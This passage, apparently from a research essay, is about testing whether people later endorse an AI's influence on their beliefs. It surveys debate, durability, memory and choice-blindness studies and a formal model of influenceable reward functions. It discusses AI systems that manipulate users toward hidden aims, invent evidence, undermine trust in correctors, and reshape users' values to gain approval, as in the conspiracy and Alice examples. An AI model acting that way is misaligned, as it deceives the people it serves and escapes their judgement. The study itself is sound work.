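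Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little. The prover can no longer win just because the estimator cannot locate the flaw.

Some sound arguments lose too. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is stable, which means that small doubts about the parts create only limited doubt about the whole. Formally, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues that is close to the patient's question, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be overturned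 before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. It shrinks quickly as arguments become more fragile or more deeply nested.

This mathematical result is about idealised debaters and does not show that patients would judge such a debate well. Three of the researchers also had to correct an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. But the result suggests a way to improve rebuttal tests by letting the rebutter say, "I cannot find the mistake, but I think there is a 40 per cent chance that there is one." The tester could check many such estimates against cases with known answers and tell the patient how reliable this rebutter's estimates have been.

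### Order, number and matching of rebuttals

The order of the arguments can matter a great deal. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in one of four detective stories. Readers identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Some of this gap could be due to the stories, because the speaking order was fixed for each story and the culprit may have been easier to spot in those where the accusing side spoke first. Earlier work had instead found an advantage for the second speaker, so Carro and colleagues had their debaters argue simultaneously.

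In a rebuttal test, the AI's case has to come first, but the tester can vary what comes last. One randomly chosen group could read the rebuttal and then a short restatement of the AI's case, and another could read the restatement first. Any difference between the groups' beliefs would be an effect of the order.

One rebuttal may be enough in many cases. In *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the person's own reasons had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, although the 95 per cent interval ran from 58 to 101 per cent. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique provided most of debate's benefit and that further exchanges added nothing measurable. Weaker judges may need more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where AI judges supervised the training of other AI systems, a weakened judge with an extra rebuttal turn was nearly as accurate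 as a standard judge without one. The patient is more like the weakened judge. Letting the AI answer the rebuttal also makes the test fairer to true claims, which may otherwise look refuted only because nobody defended them.

Matching means giving the two sides equal persuasive skill, so that the skill terms in the model cancel out. Using the same AI and word limit for both sides is a sensible start, but style can still tilt the result. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side of each debate to use more words, more jargon, faulty logic or an early framing of the case, without changing the story's evidence. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. Starting from an even split, that shift equals a skill difference of about 0.35 on the model's scale. They kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical rewrite might have less effect.

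Only 30 per cent of participants could say which side Liu and colleagues had altered. Of those who could, 48 per cent chose that side, compared with 63 per cent of everyone else. People may need help to notice such tactics, and a rebutter can help by pointing them out as well as presenting the opposing case.

The same model may also be more persuasive on one side than on the other. Jones and colleagues suggest that AI systems may argue better for positions they are already biased towards. A tester can measure this in a pilot study with an invented question on which the evidence is evenly balanced. The AI and the rebutter each argue alone to people who start at 50 per cent. If the AI moves them to 88 per cent and the rebutter only to 38, the AI's skill is about 2 in log-odds and the rebutter's is about 0.5, so the rebutter is too weak for the test.

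### What counts as passing

Under the simplest rule, a belief would pass if the rebuttal left it unchanged. This would reward AI systems for making people stubborn. Beliefs would also pass when the person refused to listen or the rebuttal was weak, and a tester cannot solve the problem of weak rebuttals by choosing people who have already heard the objections.

*Just the Facts* provides some evidence that having kept a belief through earlier arguments does not noticeably protect it from better ones. In its second experiment, the AI's arguments lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 13 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic. Before the conversation, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they had heard many arguments against their belief and discussed it with people who disagreed. The AI's effect was only 0.6 points smaller for each step up that scale, with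 an uncertainty range from 3.6 points smaller to 2.3 points larger.

People who remembered the earlier counterarguments as weak moved less, by about 3.5 points for each standard deviation in how weak they rated them. They may have had good answers, or they may dismiss most objections. Costello and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and their Bayesian comparison favours neither an effect nor its absence. The study also relied on people's reports of which counterarguments they had heard and did not test whether they could answer them. The beliefs were long-held, not ones an AI had just created.

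A better rule is that belief should change in proportion to the strength of the rebuttal. A drop in one person's belief can't show whether this happens, so the tester has to compare sound rebuttals with equally polished ones that miss the point, as with real and sham debriefs. If people who start at 80 end at 45 after a sound rebuttal and at 70 after one that misses the point, they are responding to the content.

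Courts have long had this problem with expert witnesses who explain why eyewitnesses make mistakes. According to *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, such testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of 12 studies from before 1995. Eight of those studies could also measure whether jurors got better at telling reliable eyewitnesses from unreliable ones, and they did in only two. A juror who disbelieves an unreliable eyewitness after hearing the expert might therefore have disbelieved a reliable one too. As with debriefs, the tester needs to include some true claims among those the rebutter attacks.

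Discernment can improve if the objections are specific. In the mock trials of *Individual versus group decision making*, jurors became better at distinguishing strong scientific evidence from weak when a cross-examiner exposed the flaws in the weak study. The cross-examination helped partly by making the jurors' discussion more productive, which may explain why some earlier studies without discussion found no benefit. This suggests that letting people discuss a rebuttal before they answer may help. However, in Carro and colleagues' experiments, group discussion after a debate left accuracy essentially unchanged, at 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after.

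The strictest rule is that the person must be able to answer the rebuttal. The tester could ask her to state the main objection in her own words, explain why it does or does not change her view, and then apply her explanation to a new case. The new case matters because she might otherwise repeat the AI's words without understanding them. Carro and colleagues tried something similar when they asked some participants about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Those participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) also found that people can give up false beliefs without gaining a lasting ability to judge such claims themselves.

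This rule works when the AI hid facts, because once the patient knows about all twenty trials, she can explain why two favourable ones prove little. It is too strict when she cannot follow the reasoning, because she would fail even if the AI's analysis were sound and she had good grounds for trusting it. She might then reasonably say that she cannot judge between the two experts, return to her original 30, and ask for a third opinion. The tester should record that answer as suspended judgement, not as evidence that the AI misled her.

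## When to ask

The patient's answer also depends on when the tester asks. On the evening of the conversation, she remembers what the AI told her but knows no more about the treatment than she did that morning. Five years later, she knows how the treatment went but may have forgotten most of the conversation. The tester needs to ask after she has learned something useful but before she has forgotten too much.

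### A timeline

| When | What she knows by then | What she or the tester has lost |
|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | The AI's case so far, and any tactics someone points out | Little, but she hasn't heard the whole case |
| Just after | The whole case | Little, but she still can't check it |
| After acting (first week) | What it is like to switch treatments | The chance to choose differently, if the step is irreversible |
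| After the outcome (six months) | Whether her illness improved | A clear memory of her starting belief, and a judgement unaffected by luck |
| Long after (five years) | How the choice has fitted into her life | Most of the conversation, and contact with some of the other patients |

Just after the conversation, a person may feel well informed whether or not she is. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with a persuader's inaccurate claims as with the accurate ones.

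By acting on the advice, a person can learn something she could not have learned from any argument. Some of the Claude users in a study by Sharma and colleagues sent a message the AI had drafted and only then regretted it. But acting also gives her a reason to defend her choice. And if the AI had persuaded her to have an operation instead of changing her medicine, even an honest answer a week later would come too late to help her.

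After five years, she may have got used to side effects that would have put her off at the start. She will also have talked to doctors and read more about her illness. If she approves of the change at that point, the tester can't easily tell how much of her approval comes from what she has learned and how much from having adapted to the side effects.

### How long AI-induced changes last

When people are asked matters less if the AI's effect on their beliefs lasts. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, followed people for eighteen weeks. In the first experiment, 632 Americans rated their attitude to legal markets in kidneys on a nine-point scale. Most then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued for such markets using either utilitarian arguments about the general good, deontological arguments about people's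 rights over their own bodies, emotional appeals, or a story. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own views.

The table gives the average change from the starting attitude, divided by the standard deviation of the change. Sheen does not report the first figure for stories, but it can be calculated from the test statistic.

| Argument | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
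| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Story | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

All four changes were statistically significant immediately after the exchange, and all but the emotional one were still significant a week later. At seven weeks only the story's effect was significant, and Sheen concludes that the style of argument affects how long a change lasts. The figures don't support this well, because stories and utilitarian arguments had almost the same effect at seven weeks but fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold (p = 0.045 and p = 0.08). A test comparing how much the groups changed found no significant difference.

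At eighteen weeks, people who had heard any of the arguments were still 0.32 points above where they started, down from a little under 0.6 points straight after the exchange. But the difference from the control group was significant only straight after the exchange and at one week. A small effect could still have remained at eighteen weeks, because only 350 people were left and a study of that size could easily miss it. In Sheen's second experiment, which used GPT-4o and had 867 participants, the difference from the control group was no longer significant after one week.

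Larger studies also show substantial fading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect on British adults' political attitudes remained after a month. In the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14 per cent of the effect remained after five to ten months for AI persuaders and 5 per cent for human ones. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it is hard to explain such lasting effects by saying that participants told researchers what they wanted to hear. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to the AI gave no detectably larger share of a new bonus about four and a half months later, but their earlier donations still stood.

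Some effects have shown no sign of fading after two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for 14 days after a conversation meant to make them more aware that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points at both measurements, but the margin of error is wide enough that almost half of the effect could have disappeared.

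In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the effect seemed to grow slightly over two weeks, but there were only about 50 participants. An index of how far people's moral judgements had moved in the chatbot's direction rose from 0.087 straight after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. The index for a neutral conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128.

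An effect can also seem to fade because the comparison group changes. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that talking to an AI at first corrected misconceptions better than reading a textbook passage. Two months later, the advantage had shrunk, but both groups still did better than people who had a neutral conversation. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and attributed about 62 per cent of the change in one comparison between groups to movement in the comparison group.

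Suppose one group improves by 20 points and another by 5. Two months later, the first group is 17 points above where it started and the second is 10 points above. The gap has shrunk by 8 points, from 15 to 7, but only 3 of those points come from the first group's decline, and the other 5 come from the second group's further improvement. A tester who reports only the gap might wrongly conclude that about half of the first group's improvement had disappeared.

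These studies used different topics, models and scales, so their results do not form a single curve. They suggest that much of the effect of one political conversation fades within a month or two, and that a little can last most of a year. Other changes may last longer. Many manipulation experiments end on the first day, including the one by Shen and colleagues, who name durability as an open question.

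### Why a lasting belief may not be an endorsed one

A person may hold a belief for years that she would reject if she knew more. Suppose the AI falsely told the patient that her established treatment slowly damages the kidneys. She no longer takes it, so the subject never comes up. Ten years later she still believes the claim, but only because nobody has questioned it.

A belief can also fade without the person rejecting it. If the AI's analysis was sound, the patient might forget the details and drift from 80 back towards 30 without ever finding fault with the analysis. If she saw it again, she might endorse both the belief and the way she came to it.

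The tester therefore needs to ask at follow-up whether the person has learned anything relevant since the conversation. If she hasn't, her unchanged belief adds little to what the tester knew on the first day.

A person's memory of the conversation may also be a poor basis for endorsing the way the AI treated her. In Sheen's second experiment, people who remembered the conversation more vividly a week later had moved slightly further towards the AI's position (a correlation of 0.12). How accurately they remembered an argument from the conversation was unrelated to how far they had moved (−0.01). Someone who says months later that the AI treated her fairly may remember the conversation vividly but the AI's arguments poorly.

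### Misremembering one's earlier opinion

People also forget what they used to think, and tend to assume they have always thought what they think now. In an experiment that Bem and McConnell published in 1970, students wrote essays against their own position. Their attitudes shifted, and they then remembered their original attitudes as close to the new ones.

Goethals and Reckman found the same thing in 1973 with high school students who discussed bussing for racial integration. The students in each group shared a view, and someone working for the researchers joined them to argue for the opposite one. The students moved towards that opposite view, and their memories of their original attitudes were closer to their new attitudes than to what they had first reported.

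Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, extended this to factual beliefs. In their first experiment, 128 undergraduates with fairly firm views on whether spanking is effective discipline for children recorded those views early in the semester. Seven to eleven weeks later, they read a text arguing from research for one side, reported their current belief and tried to recall their original one. Students whose text contradicted their view were more likely to change it, and their memories of the original belief tended to shift towards the new one. This bias did not depend on how they read the text or how well they understood it.

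Wolfe and Williams also describe Michael Ross's 1989 explanation, in which people start from what they think now and ask themselves whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume their views are stable, they infer that they must have thought much the same before.

If the patient's confidence is 70 after six months and she recalls starting at 60 instead of 30, she will see little change to approve or disapprove of. A tester who relied on her memory would also miscalculate retention as (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5, when it is actually (70 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 0.8.

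The remedy is to show her the recorded starting belief, ideally with a sentence she wrote at the time about her reasons. The tester should first ask for her current belief, so that the old figure cannot influence it, and then show her the 30 and the 80 before asking about the change. She may still feel she has to defend her earlier self, or doubt that the record is right. To measure how much the record affects people's answers, the tester can show it to a randomly chosen half of them.

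The person also needs a reminder of the AI's method, but rereading the whole conversation might persuade her again. A short description of what the AI did is safer, as long as someone other than the AI's developer has checked it.

### Preventing a change instead of asking about it later

Since later answers have so many problems, one alternative is to warn people during the conversation. Smith and colleagues tested this with DISARM, their interface for exposing the tactics of an AI pursuing a harmful hidden objective. After the AI's third reply, a randomly chosen group of participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labeled replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could open any labeled reply to see how the tactic worked and what hidden aim it might serve.

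Participants without the interface moved an average of 15.30 points towards the AI's objective on a 100-point scale, and those with it moved 3.30 points. Some of those 3.30 points may have come from the replies they read before the first notice. Confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups, and the disclosures had no detectable effect on it. Growing confidence is therefore a poor sign that someone has seen through an AI's tactics.

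Few people confronted the AI, even after the warning. They went along with it in about 40 per cent of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Those who went along more often tended to move further towards its objective, but this may only mean that people who were easier to persuade argued less.

A timely warning might have kept the patient from switching treatments because of an invented trial. Asking her later can reveal that she regrets switching, but it can't restore the months she lost. Preventing a false belief also avoids the problem that such beliefs can persist after they are corrected.

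Smith and colleagues found one sign that an early disclosure has an effect that a later one does not. At the end, all participants learned that the AI had a hidden aim and rated its advice again. Those who had used the interface still rated the advice lower than the other participants did on all five questions. This may be because they had learned about the aim earlier, or because the interface had shown them tactics that the debrief did not cover. Participants did not rate the belief itself again, so we can't tell how much of the 15.30-point shift the debrief would have removed.

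The results may not carry over to ordinary AI products. The interface identified the AI's tactics from the AI's own plan. When the researchers had another language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human annotators little better than chance. The experiment also took place in a single session, so it could not show whether people would start to ignore the labels over time.

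A more basic problem is that every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the experiment cannot show whether such warnings would also stop people from accepting good advice. A patient who ignored a sound analysis because of a warning might later wish she had listened. Preventing a change in belief does not show whether the person would have endorsed it, so the tester should also go back to the people the warning protected and ask whether they are glad of it.

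An experiment could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning people to receive the same disclosure during the conversation, just after it or a month later. Everyone would report their belief and their endorsement on the same final date, so any differences between the groups would come from when they learned what the AI was doing.

### A rule for choosing the dates

A workable rule is to ask as soon as the person has relevant information, and before she does anything she can't undo. If the best information will arrive only after an irreversible step, the tester should give her a debrief or a rebuttal and ask her before she takes that step, then ask again once the outcome is known.

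| What she is judging | First date | Second date |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that depended on hidden facts | As soon as she has seen the missing facts | A few weeks later, to check that she still remembers them |
| Reasoning she can't follow, with an outcome to come | After a debrief or rebuttal, before she acts | When the outcome is due |
| A long-range forecast | After a rebuttal | When the AI's shorter-range forecasts have come due |
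| A value judgement | After some weeks of thought and discussion, before any irreversible step | About a year later |
| The AI's method | Once someone has described it to her, before the outcome | After the outcome, to see whether it has swayed her |

The intervals for value judgements are guesses, but for outcomes, the subject matter often determines how long to wait. If a treatment takes three months to work, asking after one month would count it as a failure before it had time to succeed.

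Asking the person twice is better than asking once, because as she learns more, she also forgets. Soon after the conversation, she can judge the AI's method while she remembers it well and before hindsight bias can affect her answer. Later, she can use what happened to judge the treatment. If she approved of the method at first but rejects it after a bad outcome, without having learned anything new about the AI's conduct, the outcome has probably swayed her. A tester who had only her later answer might blame the AI.

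The tester has to ask the same people both times, because the totals alone don't show how many changed their answer. Suppose 80 of 100 patients approve of the change after a week and 60 approve after six months. Perhaps 20 patients stopped approving, or perhaps 40 stopped and 20 others started, in which case 60 people changed their answer instead of 20.

An early answer also helps when people drop out, as almost half of Sheen's participants had by eighteen weeks. The tester can use it to check whether those who came back had been more satisfied at first than those who didn't.

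Asking early carries a risk, because someone who has said she approves may repeat that answer later to stay consistent. The tester can measure this effect by leaving a randomly chosen group out of the first round of endorsement questions and comparing their later answers with everyone else's. The tester should also fix both dates before the study begins. Otherwise, a company could keep asking its users and publish the answers from whichever month made its AI look best.

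## Endorsement that the AI has itself shaped

Fixing the dates in advance stops a company from choosing the most flattering answers, but it does not help if the AI has already changed what the patient finds acceptable before anyone asks her. Suppose she used to care a lot about staying alert at work. Over several weeks, the AI persuades her that a sensible patient puts her long-term health first and does not fuss about tiredness. The newer treatment then leaves her exhausted, and six months later she says it was worth it. She knows the outcome, remembers the conversations and answers honestly, but she is judging the AI by a standard the AI gave her.

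### The circularity argument

Tests of hindsight and reflective endorsement judge an influence by the standards the person holds afterwards, but the influence can change those standards. It can therefore gain her approval by changing her standards instead of meeting them, and her approval may then show only that the influence worked.

Endorsement can still be useful evidence, but a tester needs some reason to think that the person's standards have survived the influence. Suppose 90 per cent of people approve of good influence, and 20 per cent of people who have kept their own standards approve of bad influence. If good and bad influence are equally common, one person's approval raises the probability that the influence was good from 50 to 82 per cent. If bad influence also changes the standards of half the people it reaches, and 90 per cent of that half approve of it, then 55 per cent of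 people approve of bad influence, and approval raises the probability only to 62 per cent. If it changes everyone's standards, people approve of good and bad influence at the same rate, so approval leaves the probability at 50 per cent.

An outcome such as a blood test can check a person's factual beliefs without relying on endorsement that the AI has shaped. Relying on her endorsement is most problematic for her values and her judgement of the AI's method, which are also what a tester has most reason to ask her about.

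### Values, trust and explanations

Besides changing the patient's values, as in the tiredness example, an AI can change whom she trusts to correct it. In the earlier calculation, a statistician's criticism lowered her confidence much less when she had less faith in the statistician's judgement. An AI could weaken such a correction in advance by telling her, for example, that hospital statisticians protect established treatments. She may also come to trust the AI more, as people did after misleading conversations in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

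The AI might instead give her an explanation for her own choice. If it praises her for weighing the evidence carefully, she may come to believe that she did, and approve of the change because she thinks it was her own work.

Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people accept such explanations easily. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap a person's choice or answer, and the person often fails to notice. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. A trick with the clipboard then reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor people's emails on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should. When asked to explain their answers, 69 per cent of participants missed at least one of the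 two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether people keep views that were falsely presented to them as their own. In the first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly switched some of the answers to the opposite side. One group was asked only to confirm the altered answers, while another was also asked to give reasons for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people found the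 same pattern.

Nobody in these experiments argued for the new view, so the participants' own reasons probably produced much of the change. Any test that asks a person to explain why she stands by a change may therefore strengthen her attachment to it. The record of her starting belief also becomes more important, because an AI that summarises an earlier conversation with "as you said, side effects don't worry you much" could have the same effect as the clipboard. The tester should keep the record where the AI cannot edit it, and ask some participants whether they endorse the change without asking for reasons.

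The experiments show that a fluent defence is poor evidence that the view was ever the person's own. But people corrected about half of the political alterations and may have held some of the other views only weakly, so the experiments don't show that people will defend anything.

### Later approval in moral philosophy

Philosophers encountered the circularity problem long before AI, mostly when considering whether one person may interfere with another for her own good. Rawls's discussion of paternalism in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) allows someone to decide for a person whose reason or will has failed, as long as he can argue that she would accept the decision once she recovered. But Rawls denies that later acceptance is enough. He imagines two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view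 against their wishes. Both would eventually accept their new beliefs sincerely, but he concludes that it would still be wrong to convert them.

The two converts in this example have swapped beliefs, and each approves of the new one. Their approval therefore cannot show that either belief is better, or that either conversion did any good.

Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, argued that consent is what justifies coercive interference for someone's own good, and that this consent can come before or after the interference. Critics objected that this would justify mind control, since someone could brainwash a person and then point to her consent. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replied that advance consent has the same weakness. If a scientist brainwashes a person into agreeing to tomorrow's operation, her agreement does not justify the operation, but nobody concludes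 that advance consent never counts. He argued that whether consent counts depends on how it came about.

Chwang thinks that when brainwashing reverses an opinion, the original opinion should count for more. This rule doesn't help with a child who grows up in a cult and never held any other view. An AI could similarly shape the first opinion of an adult who asks it about a subject she has never considered.

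Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In one of his examples, a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad of the result and still demand compensation for the wet bag. On his account, a person consents to something afterwards if she gives up any claim to compensation for it. A tester could therefore ask the patient whether she thinks the AI's developer owes her an apology or compensation. Her answer may reveal an objection to the AI's method that she would not mention if asked only whether she was glad.

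Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examined when a person's expectation that she will be glad of a choice is a good reason to make it. Expecting to be glad tomorrow that she worked on a paper tonight seems a good reason to work on it. But the reasoning fails if her gladness will be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. She would not take a drug that made her happy with terrible choices, or set out on an expedition that she knew would fool her into thinking she had made a great discovery.

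A debrief can correct for misleading evidence, but in Harman's harder cases the later attitude is reasonable and well informed. Someone who enjoys challenging authority could join the army reserves, become more respectful of authority and value the change. Parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby will love the deaf adult he becomes and will not wish he were someone else. If they choose the implant, they will be glad of that too. The same reasoning would support either choice, so the parents cannot use their future gladness to decide between them.

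Harman traces the appeal of the reasoning to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be in no worse a position to judge, she should have that preference now. Some philosophers defend a similar principle for beliefs, because a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. According to Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015), Harman rejects the principle for desires. If the patient later learns statistics, her new opinion of the reanalysis deserves more weight than her old one, but she may come to mind tiredness less without learning anything.

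Howard thinks that a person's predicted attitudes can help justify a choice made for them, but only if the chooser considers their attitudes in every relevant future. She repeats a story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. A father who asks only whether his son will one day be glad might go ahead and break the boy's legs. If he also asks what his son would think after growing up with unbroken legs, he will probably find that the son would be glad of that too, and horrified by the idea of having had them broken.

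### Good teaching changes standards too

Endorsement can count even if the AI helped to shape the standard behind it, because a rule against all such influence would exclude too much. Chwang points out that parents restrict their children and also teach them the values by which the children later appreciate the restrictions. Similarly, a course in statistics would change how the patient judged the reanalysis, but that would be no reason to trust her judgement less.

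The tester therefore has to separate acceptable from unacceptable shaping. Chwang suggests that brainwashing is wrong because it bypasses the person's rational faculties, but he leaves the exact boundary open. That boundary is especially hard to draw when a person can't check what an AI tells her, because she takes even a sound analysis largely on trust.

A more practical sign is whether the person can still find fault with the source of her new standards. A student can use what she learned in a good statistics course to find a mistake in her lecturer's work, but a cult member who has learned that all critics are corrupt will struggle to use that lesson to find mistakes in what the cult teaches.

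A tester can measure this by describing two AI systems to people who have talked to the AI under study. One system reports its trials accurately, and the other invents a trial. If 85 per cent of people approve of the accurate system and 30 per cent approve of the other, they can still tell good conduct from bad, and their approval of the AI they used is some evidence that it behaved well. If the figures are 85 and 80 per cent, their approval is very weak evidence. This check works for faults that the tester can identify beforehand. It would not detect that an AI had made the patient care less about tiredness, because caring less about tiredness is not an error.

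### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) expressed the question of whose standards should count mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Researchers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward function that scores each step. Ordinarily, the process has only one reward function, so the person's standards never change in the model.

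Their dynamic-reward model adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, includes everything that affects how the person rates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another.

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob scores the content at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Conspiracy-theorist Bob scores the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Each version of Bob scores every step this way, including steps when he is in the other state.

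Write R(θ, a) for the score that Bob gives action a when he is in state θ. Over H steps, an AI system could maximise any of three totals:

- initial preferences: Σ R(θ₀, aₜ)
- real-time preferences: Σ R(θₜ, aₜ)
- final preferences: Σ R(θ_H, aₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, and θₜ is Bob's state when the AI takes it. These are the totals for three steps if Bob starts in his natural state:

| Whose scores count | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
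|---|---|---|
| Initial Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each moment | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final Bob | 30 | 300 |

A hindsight rating corresponds to the last row, because the person judges everything by the standards she holds at the end. That row also favours conversion most strongly. With final preferences, converting Bob scores 100 even with a single step, while leaving him alone scores 10. With real-time preferences, converting him scores higher than leaving him alone from the third step onwards.

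A stronger objection from natural Bob only delays this. If he scored the content at −1,000 instead of −100, the real-time total would favour conversion from the thirteenth step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for two cognitive states and a permanent change. If the person's average long-run score is higher after the change than it could be without it, a long enough horizon always favours the change. So a tester who adds up a patient's monthly satisfaction scores could find that the case for changing the patient's standards gets stronger the longer the study lasts.

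Judging the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts in his natural state, but not if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first interacts with him. The best policy by those preferences is then to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to convert him again if he returns to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

The paper then applies the same numbers to a different story. When Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, she does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is energetic and wants the nudges. Many people who object to what happens to Bob would approve of the nudges. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the scores and the transitions can treat them differently. Distinguishing them requires a judgement about the kind of influence involved.

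### Eight rules and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what an AI should maximise. Besides Bob and Diana, they use the examples of Derek, who wants to be a poet but would be miserable as one, and a reader who trusts an AI's recommendations less when it serves her clickbait. The table gives a typical result for each rule.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Result in the examples |
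|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Converts Bob |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts Bob |
| Initial | The person at the start | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
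| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Converts Bob if the chosen version is the conspiracy theorist |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her standards develop | Leaves Bob, Derek and Diana alone |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Leaves Bob, Derek and Diana alone |

Each of the first six rules allows influence that Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable in at least one example. The last two avoid such influence, but in most of the examples they do so by having the AI do nothing, so Diana never gets her nudge. ParetoUD, which the researchers propose, allows a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as having no AI at all. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be made better for one version without being made worse for another.

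Even when all the versions agree, the AI's method may not be acceptable. In another example, a man drinks too little water, and the AI can raise his target by making him more anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD allows a moderate amount of this. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. That seems right, because the man might be glad to drink more and still object to how the AI got him to do it.

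These are toy examples with invented scores, so they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. Adding up scores also assumes that a score of 100 from one version of a person is worth the same as 100 from another, which philosophers dispute. And because a cognitive state includes beliefs, the model does not separate Bob's false beliefs from changes in what he wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could score everything as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would help if the conspiracy content had only deceived Bob, but it would not correct for any change in his values.

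They also suggest letting people score the change from one cognitive state to another. Bob could then say he would accept conversion by good evidence but not by repeated exposure. This is close to asking a person whether she endorses the method, and it could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's.

### Asking the earlier self

One remedy is to record the patient's standards before she first talks to the AI. The tester can ask how much tiredness she would accept for a given improvement in her illness, what kinds of persuasion she would object to, and whom she would want to consult if the AI and her doctor disagreed. If she later approves of something her earlier answers ruled out, the tester knows that her standards have changed.

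Treating those earlier answers as decisive assumes that the person had better standards then, which is only sometimes true. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well, and she ends up content with a bad diet. The earlier Alice seems the better judge. But they also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that treated his first answers as decisive would encourage the thoughts he needs to question.

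Advance answers are probably more reliable about methods than about values. The patient may find that tiredness bothers her less than she expected, which she could learn only by being tired. It is hard to think of anything she could learn that would make it reasonable to welcome an invented trial. If her answer about values changes, the tester should find out why before counting the change against the AI.

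The remedy also assumes that there is a record of what the person thought before the AI influenced them. Someone who has used the same AI for years may have no such record, and someone who had never thought about a subject may have had no view to record.

### Comparing people who did not use the AI

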